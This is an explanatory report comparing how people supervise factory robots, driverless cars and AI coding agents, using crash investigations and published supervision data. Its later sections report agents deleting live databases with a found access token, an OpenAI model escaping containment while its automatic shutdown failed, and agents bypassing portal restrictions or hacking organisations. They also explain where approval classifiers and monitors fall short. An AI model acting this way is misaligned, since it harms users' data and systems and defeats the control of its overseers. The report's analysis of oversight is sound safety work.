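Robots can injure some workers and still make a factory safer, because they also take over dangerous jobs such as welding and lifting. Gihleb and colleagues compared robot adoption with OSHA's injury data from 2005 to 2011. According to EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries*, they found that adding 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced annual injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers.

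This effect is surprisingly large. A reduction of 1.2 per 100 workers is 12 per 1,000, or about nine fewer injuries a year for each extra robot, and one robot is unlikely to prevent that many by itself. This may be partly because the robots were concentrated in the factories that supplied the injury data, or because companies buying robots also modernised in other ways. The direction of the result is plausible, but the figure is not a reliable basis for predicting how many injuries a new robot will prevent.

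In Ohio, robot-related claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues think that safety standards and better technology probably helped. They counted the claims but not the robots or the people working near them, and their last year of data was the first year of the pandemic. Repairs could still be seriously dangerous despite the findings of both studies, because few people enter the cells and their risk has little effect on an average over a whole workforce.

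### Driverless mine trucks

Mining companies in Western Australia use driverless haul trucks to carry ore and waste rock at open-pit mines. The trucks can't be kept in a cage because they share the site with staffed diggers, graders and water carts. Instead, they work in an autonomous zone with controlled entrances, and staffed vehicles that enter it carry equipment that transmits their position. The trucks follow a digital road map and slow down or stop when their planned path conflicts with another vehicle. They also have sensors that detect obstacles, and workers in the zone can carry a button that stops the trucks around them.

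A site controller watches the whole system from a control room, which may be hundreds of kilometres from the mine. The controller closes roads, lets vehicles into the zone and deals with stopped trucks. This is closer to air traffic control than to remote driving, so one person can handle many trucks. For example, if each truck took up a minute and a half of the controller's time per hour, someone who can safely be busy half the time could cover 20. The mine also needs people on site to remove rocks from the road, recover trucks and keep the map up to date.

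The positioning system protects people only if its map is correct and everyone understands it correctly. In August 2014, a driverless truck at a Western Australian mine turned across the path of a staffed water cart and the two collided, though nobody died. The state's mines regulator found that the cart's driver had not been fully aware of the truck's intended path, and it criticised how the site managed changes to the roads in its control system. A controller could have prevented the collision only by spotting one conflict among all the vehicles on the screen, whereas a better check on changes to the road map could have removed the conflict before either vehicle set off.

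Incident reports like this one are useful for understanding how an accident happened. They don't show whether driverless trucks are safer than staffed ones, because a mine that replaces its drivers also removes the people who would have been in the cabs. A fair comparison would need the hours each kind of truck ran and the number of people who worked near them on foot or in smaller vehicles.

### Why the counts give no risk per hour

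Factories worldwide had a record five million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). Dividing Layne's 41 deaths by this figure would not give a valid death rate, because those deaths are from one country and the count ended in 2017. Calculating the risk per robot-hour would require both a worldwide count of deaths for 2025 and the number of hours the robots worked. If they averaged 2,000 hours each, they worked 10 billion hours that year, and if they averaged 6,000, they worked 30 billion. For the same number of deaths, the risk per robot-hour would be three times as high in the first case as in the second.

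Trends in robot-related deaths are also hard to interpret. US deaths stayed at seven to nine in each of Layne's five periods, while yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories added robots at anything like that pace, deaths per robot fell considerably. This could be because robots became safer, because they jammed less often, or because factories moved people further away from them.

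Robot-hours are also the wrong measure for most of these accidents, because a robot working alone behind a fence can't hit anyone. Suppose people do maintenance in 1% of a robot's powered hours, and 24 of 41 deaths happen then. An hour of maintenance is then about 140 times as deadly as an hour of normal running, or about 27 times if maintenance takes up 5% of the hours. A company might therefore save more lives by halving the number of jams than by having someone watch the robot during normal production.

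To calculate the real figures, researchers would need to know how long robots run in automatic and manual mode, how often people enter the cells, how long they stay and whether the power is off while they are inside. Gate sensors and robot controllers could record much of this automatically. Investigators would need to note the same details after every injury, and also who or what restarted the robot. In 352 of the 1,076 Ohio claims, reviewers could not tell whether the robot had power.

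## Whether a human supervisor can prevent an accident

In several of the factory deaths, co-workers nearby couldn't stop the robot. Driverless car accidents show in more detail what a supervisor could have done, because the cars record events to within hundredths of a second and investigators have published the timings for several of them.

### Why people miss what they are watching for

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied loss of attention because radar operators were missing signals late in their shifts. In his best-known experiment, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about a sixth of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second. They knew they were being tested and a signal came every few minutes, whereas someone watching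 a good driverless car may wait weeks for a dangerous mistake.

People also stop checking a system that is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this in a 1993 paper, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers in a simplified flight simulator had to keep a marker on target while managing fuel and watching the engine gauges. An automated system handled engine faults, and the volunteers had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

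Volunteers with the consistent system caught about 33% of the faults it missed, while those with the changeable one caught about 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, people did well with either system, so those who missed faults were evidently able to spot them but had stopped looking. Faults were far more common in the simulator than in a working car, so the percentages won't apply to other jobs, but people will probably still miss more faults when a system is consistent. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites evidence of the same problem from air traffic control, plane crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

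In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge also pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person therefore faces the hardest situations, but only rarely, and has lost the skill that came from doing the whole job every day. Suppose a safety driver works 40 hours a week in a car that makes a dangerous mistake every ten hours. The driver handles four emergencies a week and stays in practice. If engineers improve the car until it makes a dangerous mistake only every 2,000 hours, the driver handles about one emergency a year, and it will probably be an unusual one, because the engineers have fixed the common faults.

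The improved car is still much safer. If the driver misses 20% of mistakes when they are common and 70% when they are rare, an uncorrected mistake happens every 50 hours with the original car and about every 2,900 hours with the improved one. But the improved car's driver catches only 30% of its mistakes, so a company that assumes its drivers catch nearly all of them will badly underestimate the remaining risk.

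### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's procedures required the safety driver to keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. NTSB investigators found that she looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it.

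An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and nothing blocked the driver's view of her from then on. But drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane in a bend, and the car came out of a bend only 3.9 seconds before impact. Allowing for this, the investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond.

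Uber's software had more time but used it poorly. It classified the woman at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then hold back hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the driver to intervene. The driver got no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

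At 44 miles an hour, with the braking force that police measured at the site, the car needed about 70 feet to stop, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. Full braking when the software recognised the emergency could therefore just about have stopped the car in time. Uber had left braking in that last second to the driver, but people need a large part of a second or more to react, so no person could have stopped the car in time.

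The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during autonomous driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash. Its system avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided it or slowed considerably.

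A second person in the car would probably have changed the outcome in Tempe. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people per car to one so that it could run more cars. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop and could also watch the road. A driver is also much less likely to watch television when a colleague is in the next seat.

Uber could have improved the supervision without hiring a second person for every car. It already had cameras facing its drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Even so, they caught 18 drivers using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. The system should detect a driver watching a phone, but it may miss one who is looking at the road and thinking about something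 else.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

The Cruise car that hit a pedestrian on 2 October 2023 had nobody on board. A human-driven Nissan struck the woman first and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped with her underneath.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timings from the investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began to move again at 1.83 seconds. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and reach a minimal risk condition. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour and came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her.

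Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still moving. They may have had about four seconds to recognise what was happening and respond, minus any video delay. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, quotes a Cruise employee's notes from interviews with the assistants. According to the notes, one assistant had seen the pedestrian land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car already pulling over. One of these assistants declined to talk to the law firm and the other didn't reply. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the team saw.

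Koopman infers that the assistants knew about the dragging almost at once. The notes do not fully support this, because someone can see a car pull over without realising that a person is underneath it. More assistants would not have prevented the dragging. People joined quickly, but nobody could have made a decision in the twentieth of a second between the car's stopping and its moving off. The car's software ended the manoeuvre early after detecting that a wheel was slipping. Otherwise, the car might have dragged the woman for up to 100 feet.

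A person in the driver's seat would have had a better chance. Exponent, the engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, accepted that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. Koopman thinks that a safety driver might also have prevented the first impact. The woman entered the car's lane only 0.78 seconds before it hit her, too late for most people to react. But she had stopped in plain view in the path of the Nissan almost four seconds before that. A cautious driver might have slowed down on seeing her, though a person in the seat may not be looking, as happened in Tempe.

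Cruise's simpler remedy was to keep the car still after such a collision. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the company recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that an updated car would have remained stationary in the October crash. That is Cruise's own assessment, but the principle is sound, because a stationary car gives remote staff time to look through the cameras, talk to people at the scene and decide whether it is safe to move. The drawback is that the stopped car blocks a lane. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded cars may have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to move off so readily.

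Cruise's staff also made poor use of the time after the car stopped. Koopman found no sign that anyone at the company called the emergency services, and a bystander had to do it. Cruise's report describes an online "war room" that more than 200 employees joined that night and the next day. Yet the first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. Its author had learned of the dragging from data held by the remote assistance centre.

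### The Waymo car and the school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A human agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus without hurting anyone.

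The investigators have not published the images the agent saw or said how long the agent looked at them, so it is still unknown why the agent gave the wrong answer. Three vehicles had driven between the Waymo and the bus and may have briefly blocked the view. A still image could also catch a flashing light while it was off, although the stop arms should have been visible from the Waymo's side of the road. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so being there in person did not guarantee that a driver would stop.

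The agent had enough time, because the car was stationary and could have waited until the children had boarded and the bus had pulled in its stop arms. Having more agents on duty, with fewer vehicles each, might have helped if this one was rushing to reach other cars, but nothing published so far suggests that. A second opinion would have been more useful. If agents answer this question wrongly once in a thousand times, two independent agents would both be wrong only once in a million. In practice they would often make the same mistake, because they would be looking at the same poor image. Even so, a second check would add little work if Waymo required it only before a car passes a stopped school bus.

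The companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office replied that the school-bus case casts doubt on this.

The case does reveal a gap in the companies' argument, because a car can check a suggested path much better than it can check the answer to a question its software could not settle. It can reject a path if its sensors detect something in the way. In Austin, though, the car requested help because its software had not determined whether the bus's signals were active, so it had no firm conclusion to compare with the agent's "No". Waymo could reduce the risk by having the car keep waiting after any "Yes", but move after a "No" only if its sensors also show no stop arm.

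Waymo's software had trouble with school buses even without a misleading answer. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company had found a fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said its cars now did better than human drivers. Austin's school district then reported five more incidents that month.

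The problem seems to have continued. On 9 November 2026, the road safety regulator NHTSA opened a review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the recall had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. It isn't known how many of them involved a remote assistant. But if the software sometimes passes a stopped school bus on its own, it can't be relied on to keep the car stopped when a remote assistant wrongly tells it to go.

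### How much the communication delay matters

Markey also asked the companies how long a signal takes to travel between a car and its remote staff. These are the one-way times his office published, in milliseconds (ms). A dash means the office gave no figure.

| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | – |
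| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

Aurora and Tesla provided neither an average nor a worst case. Tesla's omission matters most, because its staff sometimes drive the cars remotely.

The video shows a remote driver where the car was a moment ago, and the driver's command to brake then takes time to reach the car. With a delay of 250 ms each way, a car at 25 miles an hour travels 5.6 metres during the two delays, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts. At 10 miles an hour, the most that Tesla allows its remote drivers, it travels 2.2 metres during the delays. Steering is also harder, since the driver sees the effect of each correction late and may turn the wheel too far. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous.

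Delay matters less when an assistant advises a stopped car, because the car doesn't move while the message travels and the assistant usually needs several seconds to look at the scene and answer. Moving all of Waymo's overseas work to the United States would save about a fifth of a second per exchange. In the school-bus case, the assistant was in Michigan and the bus kept its stop arms out, so an image a fraction of a second old would still have shown them. Delay is therefore unlikely to explain the wrong answer, although Markey's staff raise it as a possibility.

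Their report acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how long a delay would make remote assistance dangerous. The scene around a stopped car can still change before the remote assistant answers, for example if a pedestrian steps in front of it, but the car's own sensors can usually detect such changes.

The published delays also leave out most of the time it takes a supervisor to connect and respond in an emergency. Cruise's assistants took up to five seconds to connect, and the drivers in Coventry University's simulator took an average of 13 seconds to respond even though they were already watching. Cutting the delay from 250 ms to 100 ms makes little difference when a person needs several seconds to understand what is happening.

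### Dangers that people have time to prevent

Some dangers develop too quickly for any supervisor to react. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near a school in Santa Monica, California, and hurried into the road between two stopped vehicles. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report, describes how a Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour braked by itself but still hit her, causing minor injuries. A remote assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

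No remote assistant could have stopped that car in time. At 17 miles an hour, it would have travelled more than two metres just while the video went out and the command came back. A safety driver would have avoided that delay, but the car would still have travelled more than seven metres during a one-second reaction. In the last second before an impact, only the machine's own brakes or a protective stop can act fast enough. The same is true when a robot arm suddenly restarts next to a worker.

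With two to four seconds to react, as in Tempe, an attentive person at the controls can often prevent harm. Companies shouldn't count on this, because people's attention tends to fail after months without an incident. A supervisor at the controls is most useful while a machine is new and still makes mistakes often enough to keep people alert. A second person or a camera that monitors the driver makes the supervision more reliable. Remote staff can rarely help in so little time unless they are already watching that machine and can stop it.

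Supervisors can do much more once a machine has stopped safely and stays stopped. They can find out whether someone is trapped, call an ambulance, or work out what an unfamiliar signal means. Their answers can still be wrong, as in Austin, but they have time to look again or ask a colleague. Good images and questions then matter more than a fast reply.

Supervisors have the most time to act before the danger arises. A co-worker can make sure that a robot arm's power is locked off before anyone enters the cell, since they can't pull someone away once the arm is moving. A driver can slow down beside a line of parked cars at a school, where they couldn't react in time to a child running out. Managers can also keep a machine away from places that it handles badly. Axios reported in 2025 that, after the incidents that followed Waymo's software update, Austin's school district wanted the company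 to stop operating around schools while children were arriving and leaving. The Waymo that passed the bus the following January was driving at 7:55 on a Monday morning.

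## How people supervise software agents

Remote staff have time to think once a driverless car has stopped safely. A software agent can stop before any action, and usually nothing gets worse while it waits. This is the main reason to expect software agents to be easier to supervise than robots. Coding agents are the best test of this expectation because they sometimes work on live systems and their makers have published figures on how people supervise them.

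### From permission to undo

A coding agent works in a loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. Each action is a *tool call*, a request to run a command, edit a file, open a web page or use another program. The model only writes the request. Ordinary software carries it out and can check it first.

Permissions determine what a software agent may do without asking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read files and search text freely because neither changes anything. Developers can add rules, such as always letting the agent run the program that tidies the code's layout. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that broad rules are risky. An agent that may run any Python script can do almost anything, since it can write the script itself.

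An isolated workspace, or *sandbox*, limits the damage an agent can do by cutting it off from the rest of the computer and the network. Maintaining the sandbox takes work because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Version control keeps earlier versions of the code, so the developer can compare the agent's edits with the original and restore it if necessary.

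A software agent may try to run a command that resets a database. The traditional safeguard is an approval prompt, which the developer accepts or refuses. Automated review replaces the developer with a second AI model, called a classifier. In Claude Code's version, auto mode, the classifier reads the developer's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a harmful action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to stop and ask the developer.

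The developer can also interrupt the agent at any time, and normally tests and reviews the finished change before customers use it. Fortune (2026) reports that skilled developers are moving into a "review role". It also describes AI-written code that might have passed a quick review but would have crashed a company's database. If a fault like that reaches customers, the team can use version control to restore the old code, but not to recover any orders the faulty code deleted.

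### Anthropic's study of supervision in practice

The most detailed public data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026. Anthropic's researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its programming interface, and about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. They could follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but couldn't link the customers' tool calls into sessions. For privacy reasons they also couldn't read the underlying data, so they had Claude classify the calls and sessions.

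People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of *turns* (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, because someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt. But the company acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and many interruptions have nothing to do with danger. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and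 7% came when users had enough help to continue alone.

The rise in auto-approval may partly reflect which users kept using the agent. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

The study also found that interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Waymo says its cars have also needed less help as they improved, but it gives no number. Because a session can last a minute or an afternoon, Anthropic's figures don't show how much human time an agent needs per hour of work.

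Of the customers' tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none, so they treat its estimates as an upper bound.

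People were also less involved in more difficult work. They had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

The 0.8% of actions judged irreversible amounts to about 8,000 actions in this sample. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. In practice they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as sending emails to customers. Claude had to judge each action from its immediate context, which may not show whether a deleted file has a backup.

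### People and classifiers as approvers

Newer Anthropic figures, available by August 2026, suggest that human approval is a weak safeguard. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. They also reject 39% of plans when Claude presents a whole plan for approval, so they do object when a decision seems worth their time.

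Anthropic tested how much attention people pay to permission prompts. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

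The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer with a live database might catch more. Even if developers caught three times as many commands as the testers did, they would still catch less than half as many as the classifier. Combining human review with the classifier would have added little, because people stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

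Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because developers chose their own settings. If they preferred manual approval for risky work, manual approval would look worse than it is.

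The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier tests, where it missed 17% (about nine) of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real work at the company. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the researchers examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a developer who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the work's history.

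A stricter classifier would catch more dangerous actions but would also block more harmless ones. Auto mode uses a fast first check, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the first check alone would have wrongly blocked about 850. Adding the second check reduced that to about 40, but it also raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

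Cursor, which makes a competing coding agent, has a similar system. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that Cursor's classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These are the company's own figures, and the improvement is hard to judge from them because they measure different things. The 40% covers actions at some customers, the 7% covers chats across all users, and the 4% excludes the many actions that permissions and sandboxes deal with before the classifier sees them. The figures also don't include the share of dangerous actions that the classifier misses.

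Fewer prompts let one developer supervise more agents. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes Kai, an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary. When the work affects other teams, Kai goes back to reviewing each action. This is one enthusiastic customer's habit rather than a measured supervision ratio, and it leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing the finished code.

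Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though testers in an experiment missed 86% of dangerous commands. The testers did worse the more prompts they had already seen, so a developer who gets two prompts a day may read them more carefully than one who gets 200. Users can review some actions and let others run without approval, but many choose all or nothing, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

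### Deleted databases and agents that left their limits

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody should change the working system. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent, lost data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent evidently had instructions to leave the system alone but could still change it.

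In April 2026, a similar accident hit PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. A Cursor agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the company's production database and its backups, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The disruption lasted 30 hours. PocketOS and its cloud provider, Railway, later confirmed that the data had been restored, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026).

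In Railway's own account, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a long-lived access token, a kind of digital key, on the computer's disk. The agent used it to send the deletion to Railway's programming interface, which carried it out immediately with no way to undo it. If someone had deleted the same data through Railway's website, the company would have kept the data for 48 hours. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the company is also reconsidering how much each token should allow.

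A person could have prevented the deletion by refusing the command before it ran, but had almost no chance to stop it afterwards. Storing the token elsewhere, or giving it fewer permissions, would have prevented the deletion even if no one was paying attention.

Other agents have accessed systems without authorisation. On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

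The same article lists several other cases. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and the authorities did not hear about it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records. Anthropic has admitted that its agents got out of a test environment and hacked three organisations.

These cases show that software mistakes can do serious harm and that people don't always notice them in time. They don't show how common such mistakes are, because news reports rarely cover the deletions that a prompt or a classifier stopped. Anthropic describes one such blocked deletion at its own offices. Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands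 before they ran.

### Five comparisons with robots

The table compares coding agents and similar software with the robots and driverless vehicles in the earlier sections.

| | Software agents | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing an action | Possible with a backup or a delay, but not for leaked data | Possible for a misplaced box, but not for an injury |
| Time to intervene | As long as needed before approval, often seconds afterwards | Often under a second near people, much longer after a safe stop |
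| Copies failing together | Every running copy of a model | Every machine with the same software |
| Reach of one error | Every system its passwords open | Mostly people and objects nearby |
| Logging | Commands, but not always their effects | Movements and sensor data, but often not what people did |

Most mistakes by robots and software agents are reversible. Someone can pick up an item that a warehouse robot has dropped, or discard bad code that an agent has written. The worst outcomes differ more, because a robot can kill someone, while a lost database can sometimes be restored, as Railway did with one. But software agents can also cause permanent harm. One of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's access token in a public repository. The researcher could cancel the token but could not take back any data that a stranger had already copied with it.

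Software gives supervisors more time than robots do if they check an action before it happens. A proposed command can wait all night for an answer without harming anyone, but not every robot can wait as safely. Software loses this advantage once the agent can act without approval. Nine seconds is of little use to a developer who is looking at another screen, even though it is longer than a bystander has when a robot arm restarts.

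Software agents are easier to copy than robots, and automated review gives the copies one more component in common. If thousands of agents rely on one classifier to review their commands, a kind of command that it misclassifies may get through in all of them, whereas a thousand tired developers would make somewhat different mistakes. A fleet of robots can also share a fault, but for it to affect the whole fleet, most of the robots have to meet the situation that triggers it, as Waymo's cars did when the traffic signals failed.

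How far an agent's error spreads depends mainly on its permissions. An agent in a sandbox can ruin one copy of a project, while the agent at PocketOS disrupted car rental companies that had never used the agent. A badly configured agent's errors are harder to contain than those of a robot behind a fence.

Logs make software agents easier to supervise than robots, but the advantage is limited. An investigator can usually read every command that a coding agent ran, in order. Factory accident records, such as Ohio's injury claims, contain much less detail. Driverless cars come closer to software because they record their movements in detail. But a log of commands may not show what happened in the outside world. When Claude ordered financial trades for customers' agents, Anthropic couldn't tell whether anyone had executed them. Logs also can't help prevent harm unless someone reads them in time.

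Software agents are easier to supervise when they work on a copy, test their changes and wait for review, as they do in much programming work. An agent that has an access token with broad permissions and can change a live database lacks these safeguards, and it can do more damage in a few seconds than most warehouse robots can in a day. Anthropic also points out that programs are unusually easy to test, since a developer can run the code and see whether it works. Checking an agent's legal or medical advice may take as much expertise as writing it, so results from coding probably make software agents in general look easier to supervise than they are.

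### How long it takes to stop an agent or a robot

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for stopping models across the company's research computers, with a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. A robot moving at a brisk walking pace of 1.5 metres a second would travel about 52 metres in that time, too far for anyone to work near it safely.

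The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Control Room has to reach jobs spread across a large research infrastructure, while a robot's stop button acts on one machine. A closer equivalent is a developer interrupting a single coding agent, but Anthropic's figures cover how often that happens and not how long it takes. Control Room also covers OpenAI's research but not the agents that customers run. It halts the models if it goes down itself, a good feature that it shares with a protective stop.

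A stop that takes 35 seconds is still too slow to prevent some kinds of harm. The agent at PocketOS did its damage in about a quarter of that time, so such a stop would have come too late even if someone had ordered it immediately. Stopping a model's output also doesn't cancel a command that a server has already accepted, much as a robot keeps moving for a moment after its brakes engage.

Detection usually takes much longer than stopping. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, and a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The robot would walk 2.7 kilometres in half an hour. That delay may be acceptable for an agent that spends hours looking for a way into a website, but it is too long to stop one from deleting a database. In the September escape, the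 model would have kept running for up to 15 minutes before anyone had an alert to act on, even if the shutdown itself had been perfect.

To compare robots and software agents fairly, researchers would need to know the whole time from the first sign of trouble to the end of the harmful action. Investigators published most of this for the Uber and Cruise crashes. The figures for software agents each cover only part of that time. OpenAI's 35-second figure starts at the decision, its 30-minute figure ends at the alert, and the nine-second figure from PocketOS covers only the deletion.

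Published intervention rates use different units. Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, Cursor counts chats with at least one interruption, and driverless car companies use requests per mile. These rates can't be converted into one another, because a turn can last 45 seconds or 45 minutes. Human minutes per machine-hour would work for all three, if the companies included the time people spend reading prompts, reviewing finished work and repairing damage.

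Harm is harder to put on one scale. An insurer could price a 30-hour outage and a broken leg in dollars, but neither most people nor a safety regulator would regard them as interchangeable. Comparing incident rates, even for one kind of harm, requires knowing how long the machines ran. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but this doesn't measure agent-hours, since someone who runs four agents for an hour produces four. The incident reports also come from many products besides Claude Code.

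## What foundation models change in a workplace robot

A robot with a vision-language-action model works in much the same loop as a coding agent, but it makes dozens of small movements a second, too many for a person to approve one by one. A supervisor can approve the task, watch the robot do it and deal with the outcome, but the movements depend on the model and any limits engineers have built into the robot.

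### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose a worker at a returns station tells a two-armed robot to put the shoes in the blue bin. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists each take a picture. Software cuts every picture into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers. It also converts the words of the instruction, adds the current angles of the robot's joints and feeds everything to the model. The model has learned what shoes look like from huge numbers of captioned pictures, so nobody has to program the robot to recognize them.

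Some models state the next step in words, such as "pick up the left shoe", before generating any movement. The robotics company Physical Intelligence built its π0.5 model (2025) this way. A supervisor can read the step, but the robot's movement may not match it.

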